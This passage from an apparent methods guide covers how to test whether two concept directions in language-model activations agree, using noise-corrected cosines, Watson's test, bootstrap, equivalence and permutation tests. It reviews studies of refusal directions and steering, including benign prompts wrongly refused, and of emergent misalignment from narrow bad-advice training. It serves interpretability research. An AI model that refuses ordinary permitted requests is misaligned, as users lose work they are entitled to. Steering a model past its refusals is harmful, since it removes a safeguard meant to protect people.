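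The probes for different targets must share errors to produce this pattern. If 0.71 is the reliability of a single probe, then with independent errors the expected cosine could not exceed 0.71, even if the true directions were identical. The errors are presumably shared because the compared probes have the same seed and the same training cells. A digit that clashes in its row often clashes in its column as well, so the labels overlap, and an unusual set of training cells would tilt all three probes the same way.

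This doesn't refute the researchers' interpretation. Putting their numbers into the formula gives

0.95 = 0.71 × true cosine + 0.29 × error cosine.

The error cosine can't exceed 1, so the true cosine must be at least 0.93. Shared error explains why the figure for different targets is higher than 0.71, but most of the agreement must come from something stable across seeds.

That stable part may not all be signal. The cell counts correspond to 500 puzzles of 81 cells. If each seed only splits those cells differently, any two seeds share about 80% of their training data, and 0.71 overstates how well the probes would agree on new puzzles. Still, the reliability would have to be very low to change the conclusion. With a reliability of 0.5, the true cosine would be at least 0.90. The reliability would have to drop to 0.1 before the true cosine could be as low as 0.5.

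Another probe in the study detected whether a cell was part of the original puzzle. Its direction had a cosine of only 0.16 to 0.18 with the violation probes, so sharing cells is not enough to produce 0.95. The shared labels remain the main worry, which could be tested directly by comparing a row probe from one set of puzzles with a column probe from another. Their cosine should be around 0.71 if that is the right reliability and the two targets share a direction, but much lower if shared error causes most of the agreement.

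### Rules of thumb

A cosine near zero is evidence that two directions are perpendicular only if both estimates are reliable, though many readers of interpretability papers treat it as a sign that the two concepts are independent. In the Maze version of the reasoning model, probes detected dead ends with 84% accuracy and junctions with 78%, but the average cosine between probes from different seeds was only 0.02 for dead ends and 0.07 for junctions. Even if both concepts had the same true direction, the expected cosine between a dead-end probe and a junction probe would be √(0.02 × 0.07), or about 0.04, which is close to the value for random directions. Positive shared error can also cancel a negative true cosine, leaving a measured cosine near zero.

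A cosine above some fixed cut-off does not show that two directions represent the same concept, either. In the study by Scherbakov and colleagues, the directions for warmth against coldness and empathy against indifference had a cosine of 0.943, higher than the 0.91 to 0.93 between two estimates of the *same* concept from 128 stories. To test whether such close neighbours were distinct, the researchers estimated each direction from separate halves of the stories and measured cosines between concepts across halves, so that shared sampling noise could not raise them. In all three models, the distance from each concept to its nearest neighbour was at least 2.4 times the concept's estimated noise. No fixed cut-off could separate same from different concepts, because the cosine between two estimates of one concept depends on the amount of data and may be only 0.45 when data are scarce.

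Middling values are the hardest to interpret. All of the following situations give an expected cosine of about 0.5.

| Situation | True relationship |
|---|---|
| One concept estimated from two separate sets of 100 pairs, ρ = 0.1 | identical directions |
| Two concepts estimated with reliability 0.95 | 58° apart |
| Two noise-only contrasts with a shared baseline of equal size | no concepts |
| Three equally distant groups, one serving as baseline, with unlimited data | 60° apart because of the baseline |

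Agreement between independent estimates of a single direction is a better reference point for the cosine than 0 or 1. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) estimates two directions from patient cases and compares their cosine with the cosines between split-half estimates of each direction. The same measurements can be used to formally correct for noise and to test whether two concepts share a direction.

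The raw cosine is adequate when none of the three effects is large. If both reliabilities are at least 0.95, noise shrinks the cosine by no more than 5%, and the cosine needs little correction if the directions also come from separate data and the null reflects the uneven spread. The directions that Scherbakov and colleagues built from 1,000 stories per side easily meet this reliability requirement. Even at lower reliability, the expected ranking of several candidate directions stays the same if they are equally reliable and share no data with the reference direction, because noise then shrinks all their cosines by the same factor.

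Some questions require no statistical inference. For example, an engineer about to add a steering vector may want to know how far it will move activations along another stored vector. This shift is exactly the raw cosine times the steering vector's length, however noisy the two vectors are as estimates of concepts.

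## How can one test whether two concepts share a direction?

A researcher testing whether two concepts share a direction may be asking whether the true directions are related at all, identical, or close enough to treat as one. Each question has its own null hypothesis, the claim that a test tries to reject.

| Null hypothesis | What rejecting it shows | What failing to reject it shows |
|---|---|---|
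| The true cosine is 0 | The directions are related, perhaps only weakly | Little, unless both estimates are reliable |
| The true cosine is 1 | The directions differ, perhaps by a degree or two | Any difference is too small for this sample to detect |
| The true cosine is at or below a margin, such as 0.9 | The directions are closer than the margin | The directions are too far apart, or there are too few data |

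A cosine of zero is usually the easiest null hypothesis to reject and the least informative, because many concepts are somewhat related. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, studied why training a language model on narrow bad advice makes it misbehave on unrelated questions. Nadaf compared two sets of eight directions in a 5,120-dimensional activation space. One set separated a reckless persona from a cautious one, and the other separated writing styles. Their overlap, measured as an average squared cosine, was 0.182. Chance would give about 0.0016, so the two sets are clearly related. But the overlap was below 0.30, the threshold Nadaf had set in advance for treating persona as part of style.

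Testing for exact equality has the opposite problem, since almost no two concepts have exactly the same direction. Prompts about warmth and prompts about empathy differ in vocabulary and topic, and any difference that remains after averaging tilts one direction slightly. Tests with larger samples can detect smaller tilts. Suppose both concepts have the same mean resultant length ρ and n pairs each, and their true directions are an angle φ apart. The squared distance between their average vectors then exceeds the amount expected from noise by an average of 2ρ²(1 − cos φ). If the noise is evenly spread, the standard error of this excess is about (1 − ρ²)√(8/d)/n. For ρ = 0.1 and d = 4,096, a test with 100 pairs per concept detects an angle of 19° in 80% of samples, and a test with 10,000 pairs detects an angle of 1.9° equally often.

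Two directions can therefore be demonstrably different and still close enough for a given purpose. Scherbakov and colleagues built warmth and empathy directions with a cosine of 0.943, an angle of about 19°. With enough data, a researcher would reject both the hypothesis that the cosine is 1 and the hypothesis that it is at most 0.9.

### The common-mean-direction test

Palaeomagnetists have tested for equal mean directions for decades. Heslop and Roberts explain in *Revisiting the Paleomagnetic Reversal Test* that the reversal test was designed to detect magnetisation that a rock acquired after it formed. Some lavas are magnetised along the earth's present field and others against it. If both groups preserve only their original magnetisation, reversing every direction in one group should give the two groups the same mean. Magnetisation acquired later pulls both means towards the earth's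 field at that time, so they are no longer exactly opposite.

*Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* varied how serious a missed diagnosis was relative to a false alarm. If the models represented the seriousness of these two errors as opposites, a direction fitted where one error was worse should have reversed where the other was worse, but it did not.

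The standard test is due to Geoffrey Watson. Suppose there are m concepts, with nᵢ unit differences for concept i, and let v be an estimate of the direction they would share. For each concept, the researcher computes the average cosine cᵢ between its unit differences and v, and the scatter sᵢ, which is one minus the average squared cosine. The displacement tᵢ is the part of the concept's average vector perpendicular to v, divided by cᵢ. For small angles, its length is the angle in radians between v and the concept's own mean direction. In the form derived by Ley, Swan and Verdebout (2018), in *Efficient ANOVA for directional data*, the statistic can be rearranged as

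Q = (d − 1) Σ wᵢ‖tᵢ − t̄‖², with wᵢ = nᵢcᵢ²/sᵢ,

where t̄ is the average displacement, weighted by wᵢ. Q is large when the concepts' mean directions lie farther apart than the scatter within each concept would explain. If all the mean directions are equal, Q approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with (m − 1)(d − 1) degrees of freedom. For two concepts the formula reduces to

Q = (d − 1) × w₁w₂/(w₁ + w₂) × ‖t₁ − t₂‖².

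For example, suppose two rock sites each have 50 specimens, an average cosine of 0.98 and a scatter of 0.039. Each site's weight is then about 1,230. If the two mean directions are 5° apart, Q is about 9.4. This exceeds 5.99, the critical value for two degrees of freedom, so the test rejects a common direction.

### Optimality, ranks and the bootstrap

Ley and colleagues prove that this test is valid whenever each sample has rotational symmetry and a density that rises steadily towards its mean direction. The samples may differ in concentration and in the shape of their distribution. When all of them follow von Mises–Fisher distributions, the test is also optimal for large samples and small differences between the mean directions. Optimal here means that, across these differences, the test's largest shortfall from the highest achievable power is as small as possible. The proof also covers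 Watson's original statistic from 1983, because that statistic becomes equivalent to Q in large samples.

The rank-based version is for other distributions. It replaces the cosine between each unit difference and v with that cosine's rank within its own sample, but keeps the direction in which the unit difference departs from v. A score function, chosen to suit an assumed distribution, then converts the ranks into weights. The test is optimal if the data follow the assumed distribution and remains valid if they don't. For one sharply peaked distribution in three dimensions, Watson's test needs about 55% more data than the best rank test. No rank test beats Watson's test when the data are von Mises–Fisher.

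The simulations used two samples in three dimensions, with 100 and 150 observations and 2,500 repetitions per setting. The table shows how often Watson's test rejected equality at the 5% level.

| Distributions of the two samples | ρ in each sample | Same direction | 11° apart | 23° apart | 34° apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| von Mises–Fisher, κ = 15 and 2 | 0.93 and 0.54 | 5.9% | 27% | 81% | 99% |
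| von Mises–Fisher (κ = 15) and linear | 0.93 and 0.30 | 4.7% | 10% | 29% | 58% |
| Two linear densities | 0.17 and 0.30 | 4.8% | 6% | 8% | 13% |

A linear density rises in a straight line with the cosine. In the second row, when the directions differed by 34°, the rank test with matching scores rejected equality 69% of the time, compared with 58% for Watson's test. In the last row, the test rarely detects a difference of 34°, so a non-significant result there would be almost no evidence that the directions are equal.

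Ley and colleagues compared the magnetisation of sedimentary rocks from two places in New South Wales and obtained Q = 5.967, just under the critical value of 5.991 (p = 0.051). The test does not reject equality at the conventional 5% level, but this is hardly evidence that the rocks share a source of magnetism.

All these tests assume rotational symmetry. *A Bootstrap Common Mean Direction Test* warns that palaeomagnetic data often break the assumptions of the standard tests, which can lead to false conclusions. An earlier bootstrap alternative checks whether the two groups' confidence regions overlap. This check is too lenient with ordinary 95% cones. Two cones with equal half-angles separate only when the estimates are 4.9 standard errors apart, whereas a direct test rejects a common direction once they are 3.5 apart. The overlap rule would then reject a true common direction in only 0.25%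 of samples rather than 5%, and would miss many real differences.

In 1998, Rudolf Beran and Nicholas Fisher proposed a method that estimates how far apart two directions are, which is more informative than a yes-or-no test. As Beran describes it, the method represents the relation between two directions in three dimensions by the plane containing them and the angle of rotation from one to the other. It encodes both as a single unit vector in four dimensions and uses the bootstrap to construct confidence sets for the plane and the angle. With more than two groups, it can also produce confidence sets that hold for all pairs at once. However, the method was designed for two and three dimensions.

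### Why 4,096 dimensions break the chi-squared test

The proofs behind Watson's test assume that the samples grow while the dimension stays fixed. The error in v then becomes negligible, so any reasonable estimate of the common direction works. With 100 pairs in 4,096 dimensions, the error in v is still large enough to affect the test.

Suppose two concepts have the same true direction but different values of ρ, 0.3 and 0.1, and v is the mean direction of all 200 unit differences. Then v lies about 19° from that direction. Because v includes a small part of every unit difference, each concept's average cosine with v is too high, by about 8% for the concept with ρ = 0.3 and 25% for the one with ρ = 0.1. Dividing by these unequally inflated cosines creates a spurious gap between the two displacements. Even with perfectly even noise, Q averages 2.7% above its chi-squared mean, which is 1.2 standard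 deviations when there are 4,095 degrees of freedom. The nominal 5% test would therefore reject the true hypothesis in about a third of samples.

Weighting the two samples better when computing v removes most of this error, but uneven noise is still a problem, as it is for the one-sample Watson test. If half of the noise lies in ten directions, the test rejects equality about 38% of the time even when the two concept directions are equal. Ley and colleagues' 2014 high-dimensional theorem doesn't help, because it covers a single sample and a direction specified in advance.

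### The noise-corrected cosine

In high dimensions, it is simpler to estimate the true cosine directly. Suppose concepts A and B come from disjoint sets of prompts. The inner product of their average vectors is then the average cosine between a unit difference for A and one for B. Its expected value is ρ_A ρ_B cos φ, since independent noise averages to zero. Dividing by estimates of ρ_A and ρ_B leaves an estimate of cos φ:

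noise-corrected cosine = x̄_Aᵀx̄_B / √(g_A g_B), with g = (nR̄² − 1)/(n − 1).

Here g is the unbiased estimate of ρ² for each concept, although the ratio itself has some bias in small samples.

For ρ = 0.1 and n = 100, a typical sample has R̄² = 0.0199 and g = 0.01 for each concept. If the raw cosine between the two estimates is 0.50, the inner product is 0.50 × 0.0199 = 0.00995. Dividing by 0.01 gives a corrected cosine of 1.0, so the data are consistent with a shared direction. If the raw cosine is 0.25, the same steps give 0.5, which corresponds to directions 60° apart.

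The correction can't remove errors that the two estimates share. Two perpendicular concepts whose estimates use the same neutral prompts could also have a raw cosine of 0.25, and correcting it to 0.5 would double the error. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* deals with the same problem when comparing two language models on image captions by giving the models different captions of each scene. Any peculiarity of a shared caption would make the models look more similar.

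Probe weight vectors need a split-half version of the correction for noise. The researcher splits the data for each of the concepts A and B in half, fits a probe to each half, averages the four cosines between an A probe and a B probe, and divides by √(r_A r_B). Here r_A is the cosine between the two A probes, and r_B is the cosine between the two B probes. The Spearman–Brown formula is unnecessary because every probe is fitted to half the data.

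Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) use the same idea in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* to compare how monkeys' brains and image-recognition networks separate pictures into categories. For each picture, they score how strongly the brain or network favours one category over another. They then correlate these scores across observers and divide by the split-half agreement within each observer. The corrected correlation was about 0.57 between two monkeys and averaged 0.29 between 43 networks and the monkeys. They use geometric means for both parts of the ratio, which can fail if any of the correlations is negative, so ordinary averages are safer for weak concepts.

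### How precise is the corrected value?

Let C be the true cosine and u = (1 − ρ²)/(nρ²), the squared length of the noise in an average vector relative to the signal. If both concepts have the same ρ, sample size and noise covariance, the standard error of the corrected cosine is roughly

√{[2u(1 − C²) + u²(1 + C²)]/D},

where D is the effective dimension of the noise. This assumes that the concepts lie along the noisy directions about as much as the noise itself does. For C = 0.5 and 100 pairs per concept, it gives the following values.

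| ρ | Noise even over 4,096 dimensions | Effective dimension 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.006 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 | 0.010 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.026 | 0.26 |
| 0.05 | 0.080 | 0.80 |

In the second worked example, the 95% interval would run from 0.45 to 0.55 with even noise, but from about 0 to 1 if the effective dimension were 40. The corrected value is 0.5 in both cases, so reporting it without an interval would be misleading.

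The correction is unstable when g is not clearly above zero, because a small error in g then changes the result greatly. If g is negative, the ratio is meaningless. Maier and colleagues study noise-ceiling estimators that replace negative reliabilities with zero, which works for a ceiling but not for a denominator. Their split-half estimator also applies the Spearman–Brown formula to each split before averaging, so a single split with a correlation of −0.5 contributes −2. Averaging the correlations first avoids this. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* treats the ratio as undefined when the estimated reliability is zero or negative, and doesn't interpret a statistic if this happens in more than 10% of bootstrap samples. When g is that uncertain, collecting more prompts is better than reporting a corrected cosine.

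A corrected cosine can exceed 1, and does so in about half of all samples when the true directions are identical. Researchers should not cut these values off at 1 before averaging or computing intervals, because that would bias the result downwards.

### An interval by resampling

A bootstrap interval requires resampling independent units, such as whole templates, separately for A and B. The two concepts should have different templates. Each resample gives a new corrected cosine, and the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these cosines form a 95% interval.

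The usual bootstrap needs one change because drawing with replacement produces copies, and the cosine between two copies of a unit difference is 1. In a resample of 100, about 1% of comparisons are between copies. When ρ = 0.1, this raises g from 0.01 to about 0.02 and halves the corrected cosine, so the bootstrap distribution would centre on 0.5 even if the original estimate was 1.0.

The solution is to leave out comparisons between copies of the same unit. In tests of a related similarity measure, *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* found that the ordinary bootstrap had a bias of up to about 180%, compared with less than 2% when these comparisons were set to zero. The corrected intervals are still conservative. When noise dominates, they can be up to 1.7 times too wide because resampling adds new variation to the noise already in the sample.

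### Equivalence tests

To show that two directions are nearly the same, the researcher chooses a minimum cosine before looking at the results, then tries to reject the hypothesis that the true cosine is at or below it. If the minimum is 0.9, the directions count as equivalent when the lower end of a 90% confidence interval for the cosine is above 0.9. The interval leaves 5% on each side, so this is a one-sided test at the 5% level.

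In the first worked example, the corrected cosine is 1.0 and its standard error with even noise is 0.022. The lower end of the interval is 0.96, so the directions are equivalent by this standard. With an effective dimension of 40, the estimate is the same but the standard error is 0.22, so the lower end falls to 0.64 and the test is inconclusive.

Showing that two directions are nearly perpendicular requires a margin on each side of a cosine of zero, such as −0.1 and 0.1. The researcher runs two one-sided tests, one against each margin, and both must reject. This is equivalent to checking that the whole 90% interval lies between the margins. *RankCert* (2026), a study of AI tutors, uses this procedure with the 90% interval. With ρ = 0.1, 100 pairs and even noise, an estimate of zero would have an interval of about ±0.04, which fits within these margins.

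A failure to find a difference can't replace this test. Varshney recommends that studies of compressed models report "no detected movement" rather than "preservation" unless they run an equivalence test against a margin set in advance. With 89 prompts per class, Varshney's decision rule could detect only drops in cosine of about 0.01 or more from the split-half reference.

An equivalence test can also be inconclusive. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* measured how much better one image model aligned with another image model than with three large language models. The two alignments would count as equivalent if the whole interval for the gap lay within 0.05 of zero, and as different if it lay entirely above 0.05. The estimated gap was 0.058, with an interval from 0.045 to 0.072, so neither conclusion was justified.

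The margin should depend on the intended use. At a cosine of 0.9, moving activations one unit along the first direction moves them 0.9 units along the second and 0.44 units perpendicular to it. This may be acceptable for detecting a concept but not for editing a model. Variation between templates can also help set the margin, since there is little reason to require closer agreement between two concepts than between two templates for one of them.

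### Permutation and sign-flip tests

Permutation tests rearrange the data in ways that should make no difference if the null hypothesis is true, then check whether the original statistic is unusual compared with the statistics from the rearranged data. They need no formula for the noise, but the null hypothesis they test depends on which parts of the data they rearrange.

| What the researcher rearranges | Null hypothesis | What else can cause a rejection |
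|---|---|---|
| Unit differences, shuffled between A and B | Both concepts have the same distribution of unit differences | Unequal ρ or scatter |
| A and B, swapped within each matched prompt | Swapping the concepts leaves the joint distribution unchanged | Unequal ρ or scatter |
| Signs of A's unit differences | Each difference is as likely as its opposite, so A has no direction | Any other asymmetry |
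| Signs of A's unit differences, with B's estimate fixed | A's projections on B's estimated direction are symmetric around zero | Noise in B's estimate |
| Labels of whole directions | The labels are unrelated to the cosines | Similar methods of construction |

A test that shuffles unit differences between A and B detects differences in the length of their average vectors as well as in direction. If both concepts have the same direction but ρ is 0.3 for one and 0.1 for the other, the squared distance between their average vectors is at least (0.3 − 0.1)² = 0.04 on average. With even noise, that is nearly 100 times its standard error, so the test practically always rejects.

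The fourth procedure treats B's estimated direction as exact, so it is not a valid test of whether the true cosine is zero. With ρ = 0.1 and 100 pairs per concept, ignoring B's error understates the variance of the inner product by a third. A nominal 5% test would then reject about 11% of the time when the true directions are perpendicular. An interval for the noise-corrected cosine accounts for the error in both estimated directions.

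A permutation test can also shuffle coordinates. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) computes the cosine between shifts in people's values and shifts in language models' values under eight conditions. Its permutation test shuffles the ten values within each condition, so the null hypothesis is that the value labels are interchangeable. This would be a poor assumption for activations, because some coordinates have far larger variances than others.

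Sign-flip tests are exact at any sample size if the signs are symmetric, as *Finite-sample Valid Permutation Inference under Multi-way Clustering* (2026) explains. The flips must form a group, meaning that applying any two in succession gives another flip in the set. The paper also covers data grouped in two ways at once. For example, if prompts share both subjects and templates, each subject and each template gets a random sign, and a prompt's sign is the product of its subject's sign and its template's sign.

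In a sign-flip test, the signs of related observations must flip together. Nadaf compared the first training step on insecure code with the first step on the same code presented as teaching material, treating each of 75 groups of responses as one unit. The difference was positive in 69% of groups, with a p-value of 10⁻⁴. That is the smallest value 10,000 random rearrangements can give, so it is an upper limit rather than an estimate.

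With few units, the smallest possible p-value can be too large for a test to be useful. Five templates have 32 patterns of signs, but reversing every sign leaves the length of the average unchanged, so there are only 16 distinct results. The smallest possible p-value is then 1/16, or 0.063, so no effect, however strong, could reach the 5% level. Six templates would lower the minimum to 0.031.

### Seven directions and 21 relabellings

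Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) encountered this limit in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. They built steering vectors for risk-taking in four language models. Two vectors came from the model's own choices in gambling tasks and mainly changed its behaviour. The other five came from descriptions of personality or attitudes to risk and mainly changed its questionnaire answers. They wanted to know whether vectors were more alike within these two groups than between them.

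Their statistic was the average absolute cosine within groups minus the average between groups. In each model they kept all the cosines fixed and reassigned the labels "behaviour" and "self-report". Seven vectors can be split into groups of two and five in only 21 ways, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/21, or about 0.048. Every model reached that minimum, because the actual grouping gave the largest difference of all 21.

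Kocielnik and colleagues say these p-values should not be read as evidence and instead emphasise the size of the gap, which ranged from 0.35 to 0.53. The agreement among four models adds some support, but it is not four independent tests, because the same methods and much of the same text produced the vectors in each model. Vectors in the same group were also built in similar ways. For instance, two of the five self-report vectors describe the same personality profile. The test therefore can't show whether the gap reflects a difference between self-report and behaviour or a difference in how the vectors were built.

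A second comparison in the study split four vectors into two pairs. Only three such splits exist, so its p-value could not be lower than 0.33. Adding prompts would not lower the minimum p-value in either comparison, because the number of rearrangements depends on the number of vectors. Ten vectors split evenly into two named groups would allow 252 rearrangements.

### Many pairs and many layers

Comparing 20 concepts in every layer of a 32-layer model means testing 190 pairs 32 times, or 6,080 tests. If every null hypothesis were true, about 304 tests would still reject at the 5% level.

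Holm's procedure limits the chance of any false rejection to 5%. The researcher sorts the k p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/k, the next with 0.05/(k − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The procedure remains valid when the tests are dependent, which is useful here because each concept takes part in 19 pairs. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) notes the same validity for tests that share control data.

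Whether a test rejects its null hypothesis can depend on which tests are corrected together as one family. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* corrected for multiple tests within each experiment separately, as planned. A single correction across all 29 tests would have reversed two rejections, with adjusted p-values of 0.052 and 0.070. Researchers should therefore choose the family before seeing the results.

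Holm's correction also requires many rearrangements. With 6,080 tests, the smallest p-value must be below about 0.000008, so a permutation test would need more than 120,000 rearrangements per comparison. Testing the largest statistic takes far fewer. For each rearrangement, the researcher computes the statistic for every pair and layer and records only the largest. An observed value is significant if it exceeds 95% of these maxima. This also accounts for the similarity between neighbouring layers if the statistics are on a common scale and each rearrangement applies to all layers at once.

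Another option is to compute the cosines within each layer, then average them over a fixed range of layers and run one test. Kocielnik and colleagues found that the absolute cosine between a vector and its counterpart in another layer fell from about 0.5 at two layers apart to near chance at eight layers apart. Averaging the vectors across layers before comparing them changed the cosines by a factor of about eight.

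Some claims based on several tests need no correction for multiple testing. If a researcher will claim that two concepts are equivalent only when they pass the equivalence test in all five chosen layers, each test can use the 5% level. If the claim is false, the concepts fail to meet the margin in at least one layer. They wrongly pass the test in that layer at most 5% of the time, so the researcher wrongly makes the claim at most 5% of the time. A claim that the concepts are equivalent in at least one layer does need a correction.

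Choosing a layer after looking at the results also counts as a search, even if the paper reports only one test. Picking the layer with the highest cosine, raw or corrected, inflates the result. Picking the layer with the highest estimated ρ makes the corrected cosine too low, because it favours layers where ρ is overestimated. The simplest remedy is to choose the layer on one set of prompts and run the test on another. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* chose layers on 800 images, using a rule fixed beforehand, and ran its tests on 3,200 others. It then kept the same layers for a second dataset.

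## Do angles between directions predict how a model behaves?

Steering adds a vector to a model's activations, so its effect depends on how the output responds to that vector. Let y be a number that describes the output, such as the log-odds that the model agrees with the user. For a small push of strength λ along a unit vector s,

change in y ≈ λ gᵀs,

where g is the gradient of y, the vector of rates at which y changes with each coordinate of the activation. To this approximation, only the cosine between s and g matters.

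The cosine between two steering vectors is a much weaker guide to whether their effects are similar. Two vectors that each have a cosine of 0.4 with g have identical effects, but the cosine between them can be anything from −0.68 to 1. It is about 0.16 if their components perpendicular to g are unrelated. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.9 can have opposite effects if one has a cosine of 0.22 with g and the other −0.22. Only experiments can show how often this happens in real models.

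### Agreement among activation differences

Steering can shift a behaviour as intended on average but have no effect, or the opposite effect, on many individual questions. To find out why this happens more for some behaviours than for others, Braun compared the geometry of the activations used to compute the steering vector with how well steering worked, for each of the 36 datasets in the convergence study. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences had a higher average cosine with the steering vector. It was also more reliable when the activations for the two answers were better separated along that vector.

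The average cosine with the steering vector is almost equal to the mean resultant length, R̄. It would be exactly R̄ if measured against the mean direction, and it is the same or slightly lower when measured against a difference-in-means vector. In the grammatical-number example, the average cosine is 0.77 and R̄ is 0.79.

Sampling error can't explain much of the relationship. With 250 pairs, a dataset with ρ = 0.1 gives a vector whose cosine with the true direction is 0.85, compared with 0.98 for ρ = 0.3. If only the component along the true direction matters, the first vector loses 15% of its effect, too little to make steering fail or backfire. Braun suggests instead that a single direction is a poor approximation to some behaviours, so one vector works for only some questions. That would produce a low ρ, but so would prompts that vary in many irrelevant ways. The evidence also comes from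 one model, and any correlation across 36 datasets is imprecise. A hypothetical correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.7.

Braun's second result is that vectors from the seven kinds of prompt steered about equally well overall, even though they pointed in clearly different directions. Their success also correlated across datasets, so a behaviour that was hard to steer with one kind of prompt tended to be hard to steer with the others.

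The vectors may produce the same behaviour because they share a component that causes it. The cosines of 0.32 to 0.44 among three of the prompt types would arise if each vector had a cosine of about 0.6 with a common direction and the rest of each vector were specific to its prompt format. Alternatively, the vectors may produce the behaviour through different mechanisms. Removing the common component from each vector and steering with what remains would help to distinguish these explanations.

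### Why steering varies between samples

Even a well-aligned steering vector can work on one input and fail on another. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a geometric explanation in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*. They also cite earlier work in which the separation of activations did not consistently predict steering success.

Gao and colleagues start from overlap between concepts. In d dimensions, at most d directions can be mutually perpendicular, so a model with more concepts than dimensions must have some that overlap. An input's own axis is the vector from its current representation to one that expresses the target concept. They write this vector as a sum of contributions from many concepts. The parts of those contributions perpendicular to the axis cancel out.

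A steering vector estimated from many inputs will deviate from any one input's axis. In their account, the deviation helps steering if it leans towards the target concept's component perpendicular to that axis, and hinders it if it leans towards other concepts. The difference vector can be used to estimate the size of the deviation but not its effect, because many combinations of concepts add up to the same difference.

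All vectors with a given cosine to the axis form the surface of a cone, and the cosine doesn't determine where on that surface a vector lies. At a cosine of 0.95, the perpendicular part of a unit vector still has a length of 0.31. Gao and colleagues report that they found the predicted structure in experiments with 100 concepts. However, their explanation of an individual failure depends on contributions that nobody can observe, so it can fit almost any outcome. The weaker claim, that the angle alone doesn't determine the effect, already follows from the gradient formula.

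### Three comparisons of refusal directions

The claim that a single direction controls refusal is a good test case, because three 2026 studies have compared directions for different kinds of refusal.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed difference-in-means directions for 11 categories, including hate speech, incomplete requests and requests that treat the model as human. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, compared harmful requests with questions about the model's own instructions. They fitted a linear classifier to separate each group from neutral factual questions. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared refusals due to missing knowledge with refusals on safety grounds. They wrote 213 sets of four matched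 prompts, with one prompt for each kind of refusal and an answerable control for each.

| Study | Cosine between refusal directions | Uncertainty reported | What the contrasts shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joad and colleagues | typically 0.4 to 0.6 | spread over resampled prompts | one pool of benign prompts, for ten of the 11 categories |
| Khindkar and Povarova | 0.25 | none for the cosine | all the neutral prompts |
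| Son and colleagues | 0.70 to 0.79 across six models | no confidence interval for the cosine | topics and templates, but not controls |

Joad and colleagues provide the best evidence that directions can be estimated precisely. Directions from different samples of 32 refused and 32 benign prompts in the same category had average cosines of 0.96 to 0.99. Some of these samples overlapped. There were only 50 hate-speech prompts, for example, so any two samples of 32 must share at least 14. Correcting for this overlap lowers the hate-speech value only from 0.99 to about 0.98, assuming refused and benign prompts are equally noisy. Sampling noise therefore does not explain the cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 between categories.

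The cosines are also hard to interpret because a shared baseline alone can produce a cosine of about 0.5. So they show that the categories have different mean activations, but they aren't evidence of a common refusal component.

A direction can also be estimated precisely from one source of prompts and still differ from the direction estimated from another. Joad and colleagues built a reference direction from about 20,000 prompts by contrasting harmful prompts that the model refused with benign prompts that it answered. According to the text, directions estimated from small resamples had an average cosine of 0.96 with this reference (an angle of 16°), though a summary table gives 0.92. Their average cosine with a separate reference from the XSTest benchmark was only 0.70 (46°).

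The most informative comparison by Joad and colleagues concerns benign prompts that the model wrongly refused. The direction from answered benign prompts to refused benign prompts had a cosine of only about 0.10 with the direction from answered benign prompts to refused harmful ones. Noise explains little of this low value. Agreement between repeated estimates was 0.77 for the first direction and 0.92 for the second, so the noise-corrected cosine is 0.10/√(0.77 × 0.92), or 0.12, which matches the cosine they found between the averaged directions. The use of the same answered benign prompts in both directions can't explain the low cosine either, because it would normally raise the cosine.

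The likely reason is that the two groups in the second contrast differ in harmfulness as well as in whether the model refused. A contrast between refused and answered harmful prompts holds harmfulness roughly fixed. The resulting direction had a higher cosine with the benign refusal direction, at 0.28, with a standard deviation of 0.13 over resamples. A "refusal direction" may therefore be largely a harmfulness direction, even if it is estimated precisely.

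In the steering experiments, all 11 directions made the model refuse more. At the highest strength, Gemma-2-9B refused at least 92% of both harmful and benign prompts with every direction. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act like a single control knob, but refusal rates near 100% leave little room for differences to appear. At a lower strength, the model refused 38% to 82% of benign prompts, depending on the direction.

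The directions also changed how the model refused. Adding the direction for requests that treat the model as human made Gemma cite its own limitations in all its refusals, while the hate-speech direction mostly produced safety warnings. In Llama-3-8B, safety warnings were the most common type for both directions. Removing one category's direction often left refusals in other categories intact, so two directions that have similar effects when added may not have similar effects when removed.

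### A small sample and an asymmetric effect

The cosine of 0.25 from Khindkar and Povarova is much less certain. They trained each classifier on ten prompts per class in 3,584 dimensions, which leaves it underdetermined, as they acknowledge. The two classifiers also shared all ten neutral prompts. If this gave the classifiers' errors a cosine of about 0.5, as it would for mean differences, very different true cosines could have produced the observed value.

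| Assumed reliability of each direction | True cosine implied by an observed 0.25 |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 |
| 0.3 | −0.33 |

Khindkar and Povarova checked for an effect of the shared baseline by training a classifier to separate the two refusal categories directly. It separated them perfectly in cross-validation, which shows that the categories differ. But if the two categories and the baseline were all equally far apart, the classifier would also separate the categories, and the shared baseline alone would produce a cosine of 0.5. Khindkar and Povarova found a similar cosine, 0.28, in a smaller Gemma model, but they used the same prompts, so that result doesn't test whether other prompts would give the same angle.

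Their behavioural experiment is more persuasive. They added the harmful-request direction while the model answered questions about its own instructions. The model still refused most of the time, but its use of words about danger and harm rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. Adding random vectors of the same length gave 1.1 to 2.2. Part of the increase comes from stock refusal phrases that were on the word list. The steering vectors were differences in means, but the published 75° angle is between classifier weights. The harmful-request classifier had a cosine of only 0.68 with the corresponding mean difference, so that angle doesn't describe the vectors that changed the model's wording.

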